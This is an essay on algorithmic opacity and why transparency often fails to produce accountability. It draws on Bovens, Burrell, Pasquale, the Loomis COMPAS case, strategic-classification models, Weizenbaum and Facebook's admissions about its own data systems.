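# Opacity of algorithmic systems and the limits of transparency as a route to accountability

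## What opacity, transparency and accountability mean

Algorithmic opacity means that a person with a stake in a computer system's output cannot find out how or why the system produced it. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, governments use them to choose which benefit claims to investigate, and online platforms use them to order the posts in a feed. The owner of a system, meaning the organisation that deploys it and benefits from it, sometimes keeps its workings secret and sometimes cannot explain them.

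A common proposal is transparency, which means making information about a system available to someone outside the group that runs it. Its supporters hope it will produce accountability, because owners whose systems outsiders can inspect will have to answer for what those systems do. But transparency does not guarantee accountability, and much of the disagreement about opaque systems concerns why it can fail to produce it and whether more disclosure would help.

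### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens traces it to 1085, when William I required England's property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Today, authorities owe accounts to citizens instead. The term's meaning has also become so broad that Bovens compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

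He himself defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, or a single person such as a minister or a journalist.

Scholars have disputed whether the last element belongs in the definition, since explaining and debating might be enough. Bovens keeps it because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, distinguishes answering to a forum from merely giving it information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but often secure redress. The consequence may also come from a third party, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.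 It may also be informal. Bovens includes, for example, the damage that bad publicity did to the career of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism.

By this test, a bank that posts a technical description of its credit-scoring system on its website is transparent but not yet accountable. No one is responsible for reading the description, and the bank need not reply to anyone who does. Bovens treats open government and freedom of information as prerequisites for accountability, because they supply forums with material, but not as accountability itself.

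Bovens wrote his definition of accountability with officials in mind. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) applies it to public-sector software and treats the people and organisations that build, buy and use the system as the actor. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to the AI itself and objects that we can neither question nor sanction it. Busuioc's choice gives a forum more ways to hold the actor to account, since a fine can deter a bank but not its scoring program.

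The definition of accountability leaves open which organisation must answer for a system. The European Union's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops or sells the system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) points out that this division is rarely clear in practice, because organisations adapt systems after delivery, some both develop and use them, and one party often writes the documentation from its own point of view for another to read. An organisation that bought its system may therefore have to account for it but be unable to do so without the supplier's help.

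### Five steps from disclosure to consequence

Political scientists met the gap between disclosure and accountability well before software made it pressing. Lindstedt and Naurin (2005), in *Transparency and Corruption*, separate transparency, which means that information is there for anyone willing to look, from publicity, which means that a broader audience has actually taken it in. Neither has much effect on behaviour, they argue, unless somebody can use the information as a ground for sanctions. Put together with Bovens's definition, their argument yields a chain of five steps:

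1. The owner releases information about the system.
2. The information reaches a forum.
3. The forum understands it.
4. The information supports a judgement on the owner's conduct.
5. The judgement leads to a consequence for the owner.

The information in the first step need not be computer code. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a paper on record-keeping, distinguishes records of how an organisation works from records of what happens on its service, and a forum may want either. The fourth step requires a standard as well as facts. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models (the programs behind chatbots), therefore lists standards as a separate element of accountability. An applicant may understand exactly how a bank scored her and still have no ground for complaint, because no law or policy forbids scoring people that way. On the fifth step, Fox (2007) observes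 in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* that transparency works through shame, and that people who feel no shame may not mind being exposed.

Lindstedt and Naurin put the logic into a formula. An official will take a bribe if

BC > PrA × CA

where BC is the benefit of the corrupt act, PrA the probability of having to answer for it, and CA the cost of answering. If the bribe is worth 10,000 and answering for it would cost 100,000, the official takes the money whenever the probability is below 10%. Transparency enters the formula only through PrA, and it can raise PrA only if the later steps work.

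Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, given that the one before it did. The whole chain then succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Perfect disclosure would raise the first step to 100%, but the whole chain to only 41%. If the forum cannot impose any consequence, the chain never succeeds, however much the owner publishes.

To test the argument, Lindstedt and Naurin compared 107 countries, using press freedom as a measure of transparency, education as a measure of the public's capacity to absorb information, and free elections as a measure of its power to punish. A freer press was associated with much less corruption where elections and education were strong. Where they were weak, the effect was minimal and statistically insignificant. Earlier researchers had calculated that corruption in Nigeria would fall to Belgium's level if Nigeria had Norway's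 press freedom. After allowing for Nigeria's weak elections, Lindstedt and Naurin estimated that it would fall to Albania's level, but the estimate was so uncertain that corruption might not fall at all. Because the study compared countries and used indexes of perceived corruption, its results shouldn't be used to estimate the size of an effect for software such as credit-scoring systems, but they do make it hard to assume that disclosure works by itself.

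Plentiful information can also be of the wrong kind. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states negotiate laws, has released thousands of documents and regularly broadcasts its legislative deliberations, yet scholars still rank it among the most secretive legislatures in the world. In *The Puzzle of Transparency Reforms in the Council of the EU*, Naurin (2017) explains this using political theorist Jane Mansbridge's distinction between transparency in process, a record of the talks and votes that led to a decision, and transparency in rationale, the facts and reasons on which the decision rests. The Council offers the first but very little of the second. Even with a full record of the process, a forum may be unable to judge whether the decision was justified.

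### Where opacity comes from, and for whom

The law professor Frank Pasquale defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility". *The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015) attributes it to three strategies. Real secrecy puts a barrier, such as a password, around information. Legal secrecy obliges those who know the information to keep it private. Obfuscation buries it, as when a firm answers an investigator's request with 30 million pages of documents. In one of his examples, a bad credit score costs a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the borrower will never learn exactly how the score was calculated.

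The word "remediable" assumes that opacity can be reversed. If somebody has made a thing incomprehensible on purpose, somebody with enough power can presumably undo it. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) makes that assumption harder to apply to every case. It examines systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring, and distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, which often takes the legal form of a trade secret. The second is a lack of technical skill. Most people cannot read code, so publishing it does not help them. The third arises from machine learning itself. A computer can adjust a very large number of quantities at once until its predictions improve, and nothing in that procedure ensures that people can understand the result.

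Disclosure addresses secrecy. Training, or an expert who reads on other people's behalf, can address the lack of skill. Neither does much about the mismatch between how a machine optimises and how a person reasons, since experts have the same kind of mind as everyone else. Rost (2026) compares six existing arrangements for governing AI and similarly concludes that disclosure remedies work against proprietary secrecy but become less effective as the gap in capability between system and overseer grows.

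Pasquale wants regulators to limit complexity when financiers respond to disclosure rules by making transactions more complicated, with little gain in efficiency. Opacity caused by complexity can therefore be remedied too, if regulators may require a system's owner to use something simpler. That demands much more of the owner than publication does.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser complains, in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, that Burrell never defines opacity itself. His own account, in *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), builds on the work of Paul Humphreys. On this account, a process is opaque when the responsible person cannot follow its steps from a known input to a known good output in time to act. Opacity therefore depends on who that person is and how soon they must act. For example, an analysis that takes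 a bank's engineers six months does not help an applicant who must sign a lease on Friday.

Opacity is therefore always relative to a particular person or group. Courts have long worked with the same idea. Solum (2026) notes in *Legal Theory Lexicon* that a hearing may be closed to the public but open to the parties, while a jury's deliberations are closed even to the defendant. Similarly, a scoring rule can be secret from applicants but plain to the staff who wrote it, and some systems are obscure to both.

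### Learned models

In older systems a person writes the rules, whereas a learned model's behaviour comes from fitting numbers to data. A lender, for example, might start with the records of 100,000 past borrowers. Each record shows whether the borrower repaid and contains features, the pieces of information that the model takes as input, such as income or missed payments. A training procedure then searches for a way of combining the features that predicts repayment well, and the lender applies the result to new applicants.

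A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In the simplest case, each feature has one parameter, which sets how much that feature counts. In *Beyond Transparency*, a paper on governments' use of such models, Pamuk refers to thousands to millions of parameters. The largest language models have many billions.

A neural network is a learned model made of layers of small calculating units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the products, applies a fixed formula to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The arithmetic in any one unit is simple, but it is hard to explain what thousands of them do together.

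A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is debt under 35% of income?", and each path through the questions ends in a prediction. A random forest is a large set of such trees. Each tree is trained with some randomness so that the trees differ, and the forest's prediction is the average or majority vote of the trees' predictions.

### Two lenders

Lender A uses a rule that its staff wrote. An applicant gets 40 points for no missed payment in two years, 30 points for debt under 35% of income and 30 points for three years in the same job. Lender A approves anyone with 60 points or more.

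Suppose an applicant missed a payment fourteen months ago, owes 30% of her income and has been in her job for two years. She scores 30, and Lender A refuses her. If the lender keeps the rule secret, she learns only that she was refused. If it publishes the rule, she can work out by hand how she got her score and what would change it. In ten months the missed payment will fall outside the two-year window, which will raise her score to 70. If the missed payment is a clerical error, her score should already be 70, and she knows what to dispute.

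A regulator can go further in a few minutes by checking all eight combinations of the three conditions. Any two conditions reach 60 points, and no single one does, so the rule is simply to meet at least two of the three. The extra ten points for a clean payment record never change a decision, even if the lender believes they give payment history special weight.

Even so, neither the applicant nor the regulator can tell from the rule why the debt limit is 35%, whether people who meet two conditions repay, or how many younger applicants the job condition excludes. Lender A's staff can look up the last two in their records, but they will know the reason for the 35% limit only if they remember it or wrote it down.

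Lender B uses a forest of 500 decision trees with up to 64 end points each, or up to 32,000 in all. Each end point holds an estimated chance of default. The same applicant lands at one end point in every tree. Lender B averages the 500 estimates and refuses her because the average is 9% and its limit is 8%.

Suppose Lender B publishes everything. A tree with 64 end points contains 63 questions, so the applicant receives a file of up to 31,500 questions and the 32,000 estimates. If the trees are evenly balanced, 3,000 of the questions apply to her case. Debt may come up in hundreds of trees, at different thresholds and after different earlier questions, and a smaller debt could lower the estimate in some trees and raise it in others. Nothing in the file corresponds to being 30 points short. She can still check whether Lender B used the correct income for her, if it also gives her the data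 it used.

The regulator's specialists can run the file on a computer, submit thousands of test applications, alter one feature at a time, and compare refusals across groups. With records of who repaid, they can also draw up an error profile, the rate of each kind of mistake for each group. That may be enough to find that Lender B treats some applicants unlawfully. But the regulator would base that finding on the system's behaviour, without a rule to read like the one it had for Lender A.

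Lender B's own staff have the file, the data and the training program, and they can trace any route through any tree. This does little to explain the vote of a whole forest, as Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, acknowledged. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gives single trees an A+ for interpretability. He once showed one to a group of Colorado judges to explain delays in criminal cases. One branch identified District N as slow, and on his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had known those people were dragging their feet. Forests made fewer errors than single trees on all ten data sets that Breiman compared, but he gives them an F for interpretability. He calls working out how 100 trees arrived at a vote "a Herculean task", and Lender B's forest has 500.

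When the applicant asks why Lender B refused her, its staff can either list 500 routes through the decision trees or give a summary that leaves most of them out. They can more easily explain the choices that people made. Someone at Lender B selected the past borrowers in the training data, decided which features to include and set the limit at 8%, and a regulator can demand reasons for each of those choices without examining the trees.

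## Secrecy chosen by the owner

Lender A's rule is short, with only three conditions. If an applicant doesn't know the rule, it is only because Lender A has chosen not to disclose it. To keep the rule secret, the lender can call it a trade secret, cite a confidentiality clause in a contract with its supplier, or argue that applicants would game a rule they could read.

A patent gives an inventor twenty years of exclusive use in return for publishing the invention. A trade secret requires no publication and lasts as long as the holder can keep it. As the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler explains in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), the law punishes anyone who obtains the secret by lying, spying or fraud, but allows rivals to work it out from the product or discover it independently.

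Cofone and Strandburg (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that these limits on secrecy do little to open up decision systems. A manufacturer can buy a rival's engine and take it apart, but a bank can't study a rival's lending system the same way, because the refusals go to thousands of different applicants and it lacks the rival's records of who repaid. The rival can therefore keep its system secret for longer than it needs to recover its investment.

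Contracts can hide even the existence of a system. American police departments that bought the Stingray, a device that imitates a phone tower to collect data from nearby phones, signed agreements to conceal it from defendants, courts and legislatures. Daniel Rigmaiden, whom police arrested for fraud in 2008, exposed the device after he found the word "Stingray" handwritten in his 14,000-page court file. Some courts have since ruled that police need a warrant to use the device. They already had the power to require one, but the agreements had kept information about the device from them.

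### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on a secret score came from Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe to predict whether offenders will commit new crimes. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

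Northpointe treats how COMPAS weighs its inputs as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information, because he could not check the calculation. He relied on a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court faulted a death sentence that rested partly on a report the defence never saw.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), unanimously rejected the comparison. Loomis had seen his scores and could argue against them. He could also check his answers to the 21 questions listed in the report, such as the number of his past arrests. The judge had the same copy of the report as Loomis and had seen nothing more.

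The court did restrict how the scores can be used. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Reports must also carry written warnings, including one that the developer has withheld how COMPAS weighs its factors. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS, and because it concluded that he had given the scores "little or no weight".

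That conclusion makes the case a weak test of what happens when a secret score changes a sentence. The court's reasoning about the 21 answers is also incomplete, because correct answers do not show that the program combined them sensibly. The judge's equal ignorance does not help a defendant either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available". Her colleagues had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief on the subject. The US Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views on the case but declined to hear it, as the legal blog Written Description (2017) reported.

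Seeing the answers on his COMPAS form did little to help Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York. A parole board refused to release him in July 2016, partly because of his high score for prison misconduct. He had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, but an evaluator had answered yes to question 19: "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez could see the mistake but could not tell whether it had affected his score. He compared forms with other inmates and learned of one whose score had dropped from 8 to 1 when an evaluator changed that answer. A prison official then agreed in writing that the answer on Rodríguez's form should change. Nobody redid the assessment, and he went back before the board in January 2017 with the same score. If Northpointe had published the weights, Rodríguez would not have had to compare forms, but he would still have needed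 someone to correct his.

At least 21 US states have written a trade-secret privilege into their rules of evidence. Where a privilege applies, a defendant often has to persuade the judge, before seeing the hidden material, that it could be necessary to his case. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argues that criminal courts should recognise no such privilege, because a trade secret protects a company from its competitors and a defendant is not a competitor. Wexler proposes that courts instead use protective orders, which let the defence's lawyers and experts examine the material but penalise them if they leak it.

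Companies argue that disclosure would ruin them. The developer of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures, told courts that rivals would copy his code. Yet the maker of STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival, offers defendants its source code under a protective order and says it has 54% of the American market. New York City's medical examiner claimed trade-secret privilege for a program that it had built with public money and did not need to protect from competitors. After a federal judge ordered the city to hand over the code, expert witnesses found an undisclosed function likely to help prosecutors.

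Protective orders can fail, since an expert for the defence may work for a competitor. Coca-Cola once conceded disputed facts in a lawsuit to avoid handing over its formula under a court order. Wexler accepts that risk and thinks the company should bear it, because it can sue anyone who steals the secret, while the defendant may lose his liberty. Her argument is convincing for criminal trials, but it offers less to someone turned down by a bank, who usually has neither a lawyer nor a judge to issue the order.

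### Would people game a published rule?

Some rules do need to stay secret. If a tax authority published exactly how it selects returns to audit, cheats would file returns that avoid selection. But this is only a danger under certain conditions, and Cofone and Strandburg identify four:

1. The score is an imperfect measure of what the owner cares about, so one can rise without the other.
2. The published information concerns something that people can change.
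3. Changing it costs them little enough to be worthwhile.
4. The change improves their score without making them more deserving of the decision.

Lender A's debt condition meets all four. An applicant who owes 36% of her income could borrow from her brother for a week, pay down her credit card, and pass the 35% test without becoming any more likely to repay. The job condition is much harder to game, since few people will stay in a job for three years just to get a loan. If an applicant uses the published rule to get a clerical error about a missed payment corrected, her score rises and the lender's decision becomes more accurate. Lender A therefore has some reason to hide the debt limit, though checking debts over several months would be better, and little reason to hide the rest of the rule.

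The argument is weaker still for COMPAS, which relies largely on criminal history, because a defendant cannot reduce the number of times police have arrested him.

Rules that are easy to game also tend to be poor measures. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. Hardly anyone would fake five years of volunteering at ten hours a week to meet its criteria. Many would fake a single ten-hour stint, but that was weak evidence of devotion even before the charity published the rule. Some accurate measures are also easy to game, because people can simply stop doing what is being measured. Police might identify gang members by watching who enters a hideout, for example, but the gang will move once it finds out.

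Researchers have also modeled gaming mathematically, and their results depend heavily on what they assume people do when a rule is secret. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, assume that only people who know the algorithm can respond to it strategically. They define the price of transparency as the designer's cost with an open algorithm divided by the designer's cost with a secret one.

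In practice, people who want a loan ask their friends and read advice online, then act on their best guess. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, build this into their model and define a price of opacity:

POP = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the bank's rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess at it. The first term is the share of wrong decisions when applicants adjust to their guess, and the second is the share when they adjust to the real rule. If POP is positive, secrecy makes the bank's decisions less accurate.

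For example, suppose that people with a true score of 50 or more repay their loans, and that anyone can inflate their score by up to 20 points. A bank that expects this sets its limit at 70. If it publishes the limit, everyone with a true score of at least 50 can reach 70 and nobody else can, so every decision is correct. Now suppose the bank keeps the limit secret and applicants guess that it is 65. Those with true scores between 50 and 65 raise them only to 65, and those between 65 and 70 do nothing because they think they already pass. The bank refuses all of them because of a guess that was five points too low, although they would all have repaid.

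Ghalme and colleagues simulated such behaviour with 20,222 records from the lending site Prosper. Secrecy raised the bank's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few other people's results, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. With few results to learn from, roughly half of the qualified applicants were denied an approval they would have received under the open rule. People with few contacts on the site were especially disadvantaged because they had fewer results from which to guess the rule.

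The applicants were simulated, and the experiment measured accuracy against the site's own risk ratings, not actual repayment. The simulated bank also used a rule designed for applicants who know it, which makes secrecy look worse than it would for a bank that could predict applicants' guesses about the rule. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which the price of opacity is negative.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, reach a similar conclusion using a model in which a firm can be open about its algorithm to encourage people to invest in the qualities it values. This benefits the firm under a broad set of conditions and sometimes makes its predictions more accurate, even when people can improve features that merely correlate with those qualities with almost no effort. The users are not always better off. *Fundamental Bounds on Online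 Strategic Classification* (2023) covers a decision-maker that chooses its rules partly at random. Its mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the number of decisions if it hides each random choice from the people affected, but can grow more slowly if it reveals them.

These models show that a bank cannot simply assume that secrecy protects the accuracy of its rule, though they do not establish whether any particular bank should publish. An owner who cites gaming as a reason for secrecy should be able to say which feature people would manipulate and roughly how much money or effort that would take.

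### Owners as agents of the public

Owners may also exaggerate the danger of disclosure, because secrecy hides poor work. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when an agent acts for a principal who cannot easily see how well the agent is doing. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the owners of decision systems as its agents. This is uncontroversial for a benefits office. They extend it to banks and employers, arguing that laws on discrimination and consumer protection give these firms public duties.

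Much of the argument holds even if obeying the law does not make a bank anyone's agent. The bank knows more than outsiders about the quality of its decisions, and it does not bear most of the harm to the people it wrongly refuses. It notices every borrower who defaults, but it may never hear again from a person it refused who would have repaid. It therefore has reason to spend money on preventing bad loans, to neglect wrongful refusals, and to hide that neglect from outsiders.

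Cofone and Strandburg's remedy starts with the error profile. Suppose two groups of applicants each contain 800 creditworthy people, and a lender wrongly refuses 40 in one group and 160 in the other, for error rates of 5% and 20%. If the lender treated the second group as accurately as the first, it would refuse 120 fewer creditworthy people.

Publishing these rates does not help applicants game the system or competitors copy it, because the rates do not reveal any feature, weight or limit. The same two numbers could come from Lender A's three conditions or Lender B's 500 trees. A creditworthy woman in the second group learns that her group's risk of a wrongful refusal is four times the first group's, but not whether paying down her credit card or staying in her job would improve her chances.

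A regulator, however, learns that something needs explaining. Cofone and Strandburg propose that such a gap should create a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the law assumes there is a problem unless the owner shows otherwise. The lender might show that it has few past records for the second group and that collecting more would be very expensive. If its explanation is inadequate, it would have to disclose more in stages, perhaps starting with the sources of its training data and later opening the model to an auditor. A complainant would no longer have to prove a fault using information that only the owner has.

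The profile also helps test the owner's excuses. Gaming leads a system to approve people who do not deserve it. If the system already approves many such people and its owner has done little about it, the owner's sudden concern about gaming is hard to believe.

The main difficulty is measurement, because a lender does not normally learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, and so will not have the figure of 160 on file. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating it from test data or from a closer review of a sample of cases, and they would treat an owner's failure to produce any estimate as a warning sign. Where nobody can establish which decisions were right, they would let a marked difference in approval rates between groups trigger the presumption. This signal is cruder because the groups may contain different proportions of creditworthy people.

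Outsiders can sometimes calculate a system's error profile without seeing its weights, as journalists at ProPublica did for COMPAS. Using the records of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk, and more likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. The Wisconsin court responded to the analysis by requiring a written warning about such studies. Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, the system's owner would have had to justify such a disparity or disclose more.

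### What AI developers choose to disclose

Where the law doesn't require disclosure, owners decide what to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large models that other firms adapt for chatbots and other products. It scores each company on 100 indicators, which cover topics such as the data, labour and computing power used to build a model.

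For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, researchers collected public information on ten companies and let them contest their scores, which averaged 37 out of 100. For the second, in May 2024, they asked companies to submit reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies had set up internal processes to prepare these reports and released previously unpublished information. Much of the improvement therefore came from researchers asking for information in a standard form and publishing the answers side by side.

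In the newest edition, from December 2025, the average fell to 40. That edition introduced new indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall partly reflects a different test. But companies can also withhold information that they volunteered the year before. The European Union has made some disclosure compulsory through the AI Act, whose transparency requirements for these models drew on the 2023 index.

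## Why software outgrows the people who write it

A law such as the AI Act can require owners to disclose what they know about their systems, but owners often know less than outsiders assume. Large organisations run programs that no one on their staff fully understands, even when people wrote every line and the programs use no machine learning.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to "incomprehensible programs". He had already set out the core of the argument in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), which contrasts programs that rest on a theory with programs that merely work. Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, rested on explicit theory. A user who rejected one of its answers, and could rule out a programming error, was disagreeing with mathematics that he could look up. By contrast, the systems that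 selected targets in Vietnam were "enormous patchworks of programming techniques". Teams built such systems over many years, and most of the original programmers had moved on by the time anyone used them.

Weizenbaum argued that organisations make decisions by rules that no one knows explicitly, and that they cannot change those rules much, because a substantial change to a program that nobody understands will probably break it. His conclusion that responsibility "has altogether evaporated" goes too far, because an official who relies on a program he cannot explain has still chosen to rely on it, and a forum can ask him to justify that choice.

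A system can also be more opaque to the people who maintain it than to the people who use it. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg (1980) gives the example of an airline's reservation system, which may be perfectly clear to the clerks who use it daily but not to the analysts who have to modify it.

### How the knowledge disappears

The simplest cause is size. Suppose a careful engineer reads 200 lines of code an hour. A million lines would take her 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, and her colleagues would be changing the code while she read. Meta (2025), the company that owns Facebook, refers to "billions of lines of continuously evolving code". One billion lines would take her 2,500 working years. Companies therefore divide the work among many authors, each of whom knows one part, and perhaps nobody knows how the parts affect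 each other.

The programmers then leave, and the code they leave behind records what the computer should do but rarely why, as with Lender A's 35% debt limit. Sometimes little knowledge was shared even before anyone left. Weizenbaum (1976), in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, describes programmers who document nothing and whose programs only they understand, if anyone does.

Old code also tends to stay, because an engineer can safely delete it only if she knows that nothing depends on it. Meta (2026) reports that one of its data-processing pipelines had dozens of values labelled "deprecated" (obsolete) that engineers must never remove, because the system still needs them to read data correctly. A newcomer would naturally take the label as permission to delete them. Keeping old code is also risky, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012 when a faulty update reactivated some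 of its own.

The same pipeline has many hidden dependencies. Adding one data field means changing six subsystems and keeping them consistent. One stage gives a field a temporary name that a later stage replaces, and using the wrong name causes a silent failure. Two configuration modes use different names for the same operation, and swapping the names silently produces wrong output. These details are trivial once someone points them out, but Meta's engineers had never written them down.

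Finally, what a program does depends on data and settings that are not in its code. Tools that analyse code without running it can list the routes data could take, including some it never takes. Meta therefore also samples the values passing through its live systems and looks for matches. A match is easy to find if a user of Facebook's dating service enters "Buddhist" and the same word appears in a log. But if a program receives a list of two religions and logs only the number 2, nothing matches, and a person may have to work out what happened.

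Even someone with all the code and data may be unable to explain a particular output. *What computers shouldn’t do*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture notes on Weizenbaum, uses the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person can know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move, because the move resulted from comparing an enormous number of positions.

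### The arithmetic of settings

Lender A's rule has three conditions, so a regulator can check all eight combinations by hand. Each additional on/off setting doubles the number of combinations. Thirty settings give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, which a computer testing 1,000 a second needs 12 days to check. Sixty settings give about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, which would take the same computer about 37 million years.

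Engineers don't test every combination of settings, and often they don't need to. Many faults appear whenever two settings have particular values, and eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values among thirty on/off settings. But a fault that requires ten settings to have particular values will appear in only about one random test in 1,024, and nobody knows in advance how many settings the worst fault involves.

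The estimate of 37 million years is also based on the assumption that any setting can affect any other. If the sixty settings fall into twenty separate groups of three, engineers can check each group by itself, which takes only 160 tests. This is why programmers try to build software from independent modules. Hidden dependencies are so damaging because they connect groups that everyone believed were separate, so passing the 160 tests no longer shows that every combination of settings works.

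### What a proof can settle

Testing covers little of what a program can do, and a program that reads other programs cannot always predict the rest. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a question about a program's behaviour has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no single method can answer it correctly for all programs.

No checker can determine, for every possible lending program, whether it would ever approve an applicant under 18. If such a checker existed, we could take any program P and write a lending program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, approves everybody. This lending program would approve minors if and only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

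The theorem still allows useful checks on programs. A checker can be useful even if it sometimes returns "don't know", and programmers can write code in a style that makes checking easier. People can also prove that a particular program is correct. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this for seL4, a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. They proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as a formal specification requires, assuming among other things that the hardware works properly.

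The computer-checked proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years. At the same rate per line of code verified, a billion lines of code would take more than two million person-years. The labor required would rule out a complete proof for a company like Meta even if Rice's theorem did not apply.

### Complexity and speed

The harm a misunderstood system does depends partly on how fast it acts. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He calls a system interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. He calls it tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, so that trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong. Perrow thinks serious accidents are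 inevitable in a system with both properties, and that extra safety devices can make such a system more dangerous by adding interactions.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast, and argued that training, redundancy and a habit of reporting mistakes kept accidents rare. A rare accident can still be inevitable in the long run, so the two sides were partly addressing different questions.

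Coupling is the more useful half of Perrow's theory for accountability, because an owner can often loosen it without understanding its software any better. A benefits office, for example, can wait a month after sending a computer-generated demand for repayment before it collects the money, which gives the claimant time to object. Weizenbaum quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that criticism of a machine may come too late to matter. A delay leaves time for criticism, but it helps only if the owner listens. For years the British Post Office did not listen when branch managers complained about its Horizon accounting system.

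### What Facebook knew about its own data

The best public evidence of a large company losing track of its software comes from Facebook. In 2021 privacy engineers on its advertising side wrote a memo about new privacy laws around the world, and the news site Motherboard obtained it the following year. European law lets companies collect personal data only for specified purposes and bars them from reusing it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The engineers wrote that Facebook lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, so it could not confidently promise to keep certain data from being used for a certain purpose. They compared the problem to putting ink back in its bottle after pouring it into a lake.

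Carroll (2022), in *Leak Reveals Facebook Data Management At Odds with GDPR*, also reports that when users opted out, Facebook stopped using some of their data to rank or target ads but continued to use it in training. The engineers estimated that an efficient way of filtering out these users would take "multiple years" to build. Facebook replied that the memo left out its existing controls and did not show that it was breaking the law, but its representatives accepted that it did not have technical control over every piece of data.

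A court ran into the same problem in a lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The plaintiffs wanted to see what data Facebook held on them. Facebook supplied little beyond what any user can download and argued that the rest was outside the scope of the case, but the judge ruled against it in 2020. In March 2022, a court-appointed expert, Daniel Garrie, asked two veteran Facebook engineers what personal data 55 of the company's subsystems contained (The Intercept, 2022). Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, said he didn't believe any single person could answer, and that even a team would need significant effort to do so.

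Garrie said that someone must have a diagram. Zarashaw told him that Facebook's engineers produce few such documents and that "effectively the code is its own design document often", which he had found terrifying when he joined. Zarashaw also said that finding what might be missing from the file users can download would take even more work than creating the file had.

In Motherboard's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don’t Know What They Do With Your Data*, a Meta spokesperson responds that nobody should be surprised if no single engineer can say where every piece of information is. That is reasonable, since no single accountant knows all of a bank's transactions either. But a bank has ledgers in which a team can look them up, and Facebook had few comparable records.

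Both pieces of evidence come from people whose motives may have affected what they said. The engineers who wrote the memo wanted the company to spend money on their problem, so they had a reason to make it sound bad. The witnesses worked for a company that was trying to limit what it handed over, and a former employee told Motherboard that the disorder gave Facebook "legal cover", since it could plausibly claim not to know what it had. But the two accounts agree despite these different motives, so there is little reason to doubt their main points.

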